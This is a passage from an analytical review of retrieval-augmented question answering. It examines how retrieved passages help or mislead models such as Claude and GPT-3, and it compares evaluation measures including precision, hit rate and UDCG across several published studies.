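For 19.2% of the questions, or about 200, exactly one of Claude's two answers was correct, which Wang and colleagues call a knowledge conflict. The closed-book answer was right in 47.4% of these cases and the answer with passages in 52.6%, so retrieval made about 95 correct answers wrong and corrected about 105 wrong ones. With so many changes in both directions, the net gain of 10 correct answers, or 1 percentage point, has a margin of error of about 2.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

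For most of the models, conflicts were most common when precision was about 10%, and much less common at zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a search finds no passage with the answer, the results tend to be irrelevant rather than wrong. The passages then don't give the model a competing answer. At 10%, the passages are probably about the right subject, but the nine without the answer may name similar people or films. As precision rises further, more passages support the correct answer, which is often the one the model would give without retrieval.

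The definition of a conflict may also contribute to the low conflict rate at zero precision. If the breakdown by precision uses the same definition as the overall figure, a conflict requires one of the two answers, with or without retrieval, to be correct. Retrieval can rarely correct a wrong answer without a matching passage, so nearly all of these conflicts must be cases where it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. There may also be few correct answers to begin with, because facts that are hard to find are often facts the model doesn't know. The low rate therefore doesn't mean that the passages are harmless.

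An earlier experiment on PopQA, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, compared GPT-3's closed-book answers with its answers after reading Contriever's top passage. The results are easier to interpret because there was only one passage per question, so precision was either 0% or 100%.

| Closed-book answer | Answer with the passage | Share of questions | Passages with an answer match |
|---|---|---|---|
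| Correct | Correct | 24% | 83% |
| Correct | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Correct | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the retrieved passage contained an accepted answer for 42% of all questions. The figure was 88% for questions the model answered correctly only with retrieval, and 14% for questions it answered correctly only without retrieval.

The same numbers also give GPT-3's accuracy with and without a match. For example, about 35% of all questions (24% × 0.83 + 17% × 0.88) had both a matching passage and a correct final answer. Dividing this by the 42% of questions with a matching passage gives an accuracy of 84% with a match.

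| Top passage | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Has an answer match | 51% | 84% |
| Has no answer match | 22% | 10% |

A matching passage raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 33 points, while a passage without a match cut it roughly in half. With the passages, GPT-3 was more than 70 points more accurate on questions with a match than on those without. Comparing only these final accuracies would exaggerate the effect of the match, because the two groups were already nearly 30 points apart before GPT-3 was given the passages.

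Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 1,500 questions, a third of which came from Natural Questions. Every model answered at least as well with the passages as without them in more than 80% of cases, which they call "surprisingly high" robustness.

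Their result is consistent with the Google study. Adding passages made 95 of Claude's correct answers wrong, about 9% of all questions, so by the same measure it would score 91%. The score looks high partly because a wrong closed-book answer can't get worse. Of the 568 questions that Claude answered correctly on its own, it got about one in six wrong when given the passages. Cao and colleagues also found that larger models sometimes score lower, because they know more answers and so have more correct answers that can become wrong.

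### Correct answers without evidence and wrong answers with it

Models often answer correctly even when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information, which makes precision a weaker predictor of accuracy. Joren and colleagues tested this on FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time, and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which often require several facts. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each question's passages as sufficient or insufficient to answer it. The leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages.

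Joren and colleagues think the models' own knowledge explains most of these answers. But many remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without any context. Some were easy to guess, such as the answers to yes/no questions or to a question about which of two bands has more members. In other cases, the context supplied part of the answer. For a question about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return*, the context listed the cast but not her role in a television series, so the model had to know that role already.

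Mistakes in Gemini's labels probably explain only a small part of the result. In the earlier test on 115 cases, 4 of the 53 contexts Gemini labeled insufficient were actually sufficient.

The models also failed when the context was sufficient, usually by giving a wrong answer instead of declining. Some of these answers followed the context but disagreed with the dataset's accepted answer. In other cases, the model had all the facts but combined them incorrectly or made an arithmetic mistake.

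With ordinary Google searches, about 733 of the 1,042 questions had at least one matching passage, but Claude answered only 578 correctly. Even if every correct answer came from a question with a match, it got at least about 155 of the questions with a match wrong. That is at least 21% of them overall, 33% for Natural Questions and 6% for TriviaQA. Some of these matches were surely false, so the model didn't cause all of these errors.

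Irrelevant passages can also harm users without lowering accuracy, if they lead a model to give a confident wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know." Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%.

Knowing whether the context is sufficient can help predict errors. Joren and colleagues built a simple model to predict wrong answers from the generator's stated confidence, then added a label for whether the context was sufficient. The system declined to answer the questions with the highest predicted risk of error. For Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, adding the label improved accuracy on the remaining questions by more than 10% when the system declined the most questions. For the same generator on MuSiQue, the label's fitted weight was zero.

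### Retrieving more passages

Increasing k raises the hit rate but usually lowers precision. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) tested how increasing k affects the answers, using 500 SQuAD questions and FLAN-T5-base, a small older model. A search counted as a hit if it returned text from the paragraph the question was based on. The table gives averages over several passage lengths, with and without reranking.

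| k | Hit rate | Answer string in the prompt | Exactly correct | F1 (word overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 0.426 |

Retrieving five passages instead of three raised the hit rate by 5.6 points, but the share of exactly correct answers fell by 11.4 points. Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracted the model or made the prompt too long.

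Prompt length may explain much of the drop. The program cut each prompt to 512 tokens, and the average prompt at k = 5 was 470 tokens long. The question came after the passages, so a cut from the end would remove the question first. With passages of up to 140 tokens, 26% of answers were exactly correct at k = 4 and 45% at k = 5, although the answer string was in the prompt about equally often. If distraction were the main problem, the fifth passage should have made the results worse.

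Giving more passages to the larger models that Cao and colleagues tested usually did not make their answers worse. For every model, the answer with a given number of passages was at least as good as with any smaller number in more than 80% of cases. The decline in Muthyam's test is therefore a good reason to check a particular system, but not evidence that five passages are generally too many.

### Scoring passages by their effect on the generator

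Precision gives every irrelevant passage the same weight, even though some are much more misleading than others. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (October 2025) measures how misleading a passage is by giving it to a generator on its own, with instructions to decline if the generator can't find the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the generator answers anyway.

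In one experiment, six models answered questions from Natural Questions using one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, so precision was always 20%. The models were 81–90% accurate when the irrelevant passages had a distracting effect below 0.2, and 76–84% accurate when it was above 0.8. Each model's accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with the more distracting passages, a difference that precision can't predict.

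To include this effect, the researchers gave each passage a utility score:

- For a relevant passage, u is the probability that the generator answers when it reads only that passage.
- For an irrelevant passage, u is the same probability with a minus sign.

Their measure, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), combines the scores of the k passages:

UDCG = σ((sum of positive scores + γ × sum of negative scores) / k)

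The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers set γ to 1/3, so a misleading passage counts for less than a useful one. If one relevant passage scores 0.9 and four irrelevant ones score −0.1 each, UDCG is σ(0.153), or about 0.54. If the irrelevant passages score −0.9 each, UDCG falls to σ(−0.06), or about 0.49.

To test the measure, the researchers created ten sets of five passages for each question. They ranked the sets by result, with correct answers first, refusals next and wrong answers last. They calculated the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the ranking by each measure. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The table shows the published correlations averaged over six models and five datasets, including the four discussed here.

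| Measure | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| UDCG | 0.64 |
| Precision | 0.58 |
| Hit rate | 0.56 |
| nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top | 0.54 |
| MRR | 0.54 |

The paper reports a gain of up to 36% over traditional measures, but these averages show gains of 18% over nDCG and 11% over precision. A version of UDCG that also learned how much each position mattered did barely better. An older usefulness measure, eRAG, averaged only 0.18. It scores each passage by how closely the answer generated from that passage alone matches the wording of the reference answer, and it doesn't penalize distracting passages.

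Comparing different sets of passages for the same question gives better evidence than comparing questions, because it rules out differences in question difficulty. But the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the set contained a relevant passage, and half of the sets had none. This rule itself produces some of the correlation for every measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet assigned the relevance labels, and precision based on string matching might predict correct answers less well.

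UDCG is also harder to use than precision. It needs the generator's output probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Changing the generator can change the scores, even if the retriever returns the same passages.

### Retrieval failures and generation failures

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) examined 200 wrong answers from a system that can search several times before answering. The errors came equally from TriviaQA and three datasets of multi-step questions. A language model sorted them by cause, and human experts checked the results.

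| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Retrieval didn't find the evidence | 32.5% |
| The generator had the evidence but answered wrongly | 31.0% |
| The system's control logic failed, for example by stopping the search too soon | 36.5% |

With 200 errors, each share has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so the three causes may be equally common. On TriviaQA, where most questions need only one fact, retrieval caused 47% of the errors. Aghajani Asl and colleagues found that retrieval failed mainly because the corpus lacked the information. Typical generation errors included choosing the wrong name from several in the evidence and answering "1922" when the question asked for a decade.

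*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* also separates retrieval failures from generation failures. The first 25 passages included a relevant one for 87% of questions, so retrieval failed for the other 13%. The researchers then moved the passages labeled relevant to the top and gave each model the first five. The six models answered 72–78% of all questions correctly, so generation failed for another 9–15%. Choosing passages by utility instead raised accuracy by at most 2 points but roughly halved the wrong answers, because the models declined to answer more often.

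The balance between the two kinds of failure can change with k. In Muthyam's experiment, the prompt lacked the answer string for 30% of questions at k = 2 and 20% at k = 5. The share of questions where the prompt contained the string but the model's answer was not exactly correct rose from at least 24% to at least 43%, though cut-off prompts may have caused some of these failures.

Improving retrieval won't necessarily fix every error caused by retrieval, because the generator may still misread the missing evidence once it is supplied. Finding out whether better retrieval would fix these errors requires asking the same questions again with different passages.

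### Experiments that change the passages

Muthyam made retrieval worse by replacing each retrieved passage with a random one at a set probability. As this probability rose from 10% to 30%, the hit rate fell from 71.1% to 56.1%, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.1% to 33.9%. Accuracy fell by about half a point for each point of hit rate lost. The questions stayed the same, so the change in passages caused the drop. But random passages are easier to ignore than passages from a real search that are on topic but lack the answer.

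Wang and colleagues ran a harsher test with RGB, a benchmark that supplies both helpful and unhelpful passages. They gave Claude five unhelpful passages per question, chosen from the highest-ranked ones, and its accuracy was more than 50 points lower than without any passages. The losses were much smaller on the four datasets, where most questions had at least one matching passage.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested the effect of adding a passage that contains an accepted answer, using 756 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model couldn't answer without retrieval, its accuracy was 8.0% with ordinary dense retrieval and 14.6% when the added passage came first. On questions it could answer without retrieval, it still answered 48.8% correctly with ordinary retrieval and 58.4% with the added passage.

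Pandey concludes that the main problem for small models is using the retrieved text, not finding it. False matches, where a passage contains the answer string but doesn't support the answer, may be at least as important. The corpus contained only about 2% of Wikipedia, so it usually lacked the article with the best evidence. Yet the program found an accepted answer string somewhere in the corpus for 75.6% of the original 1,000 questions. Other articles can state the same fact, but many of these passages probably contained the right name or number by chance.

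The model's refusals, which made up 24% of its failures with the added passages, are consistent with this, since declining was reasonable if the passage didn't answer the question. Strict grading also accounted for some failures, since accepting longer answers and partial matches would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Repeating the test with passages that people had confirmed as evidence would show how much of the remaining failure comes from the model.
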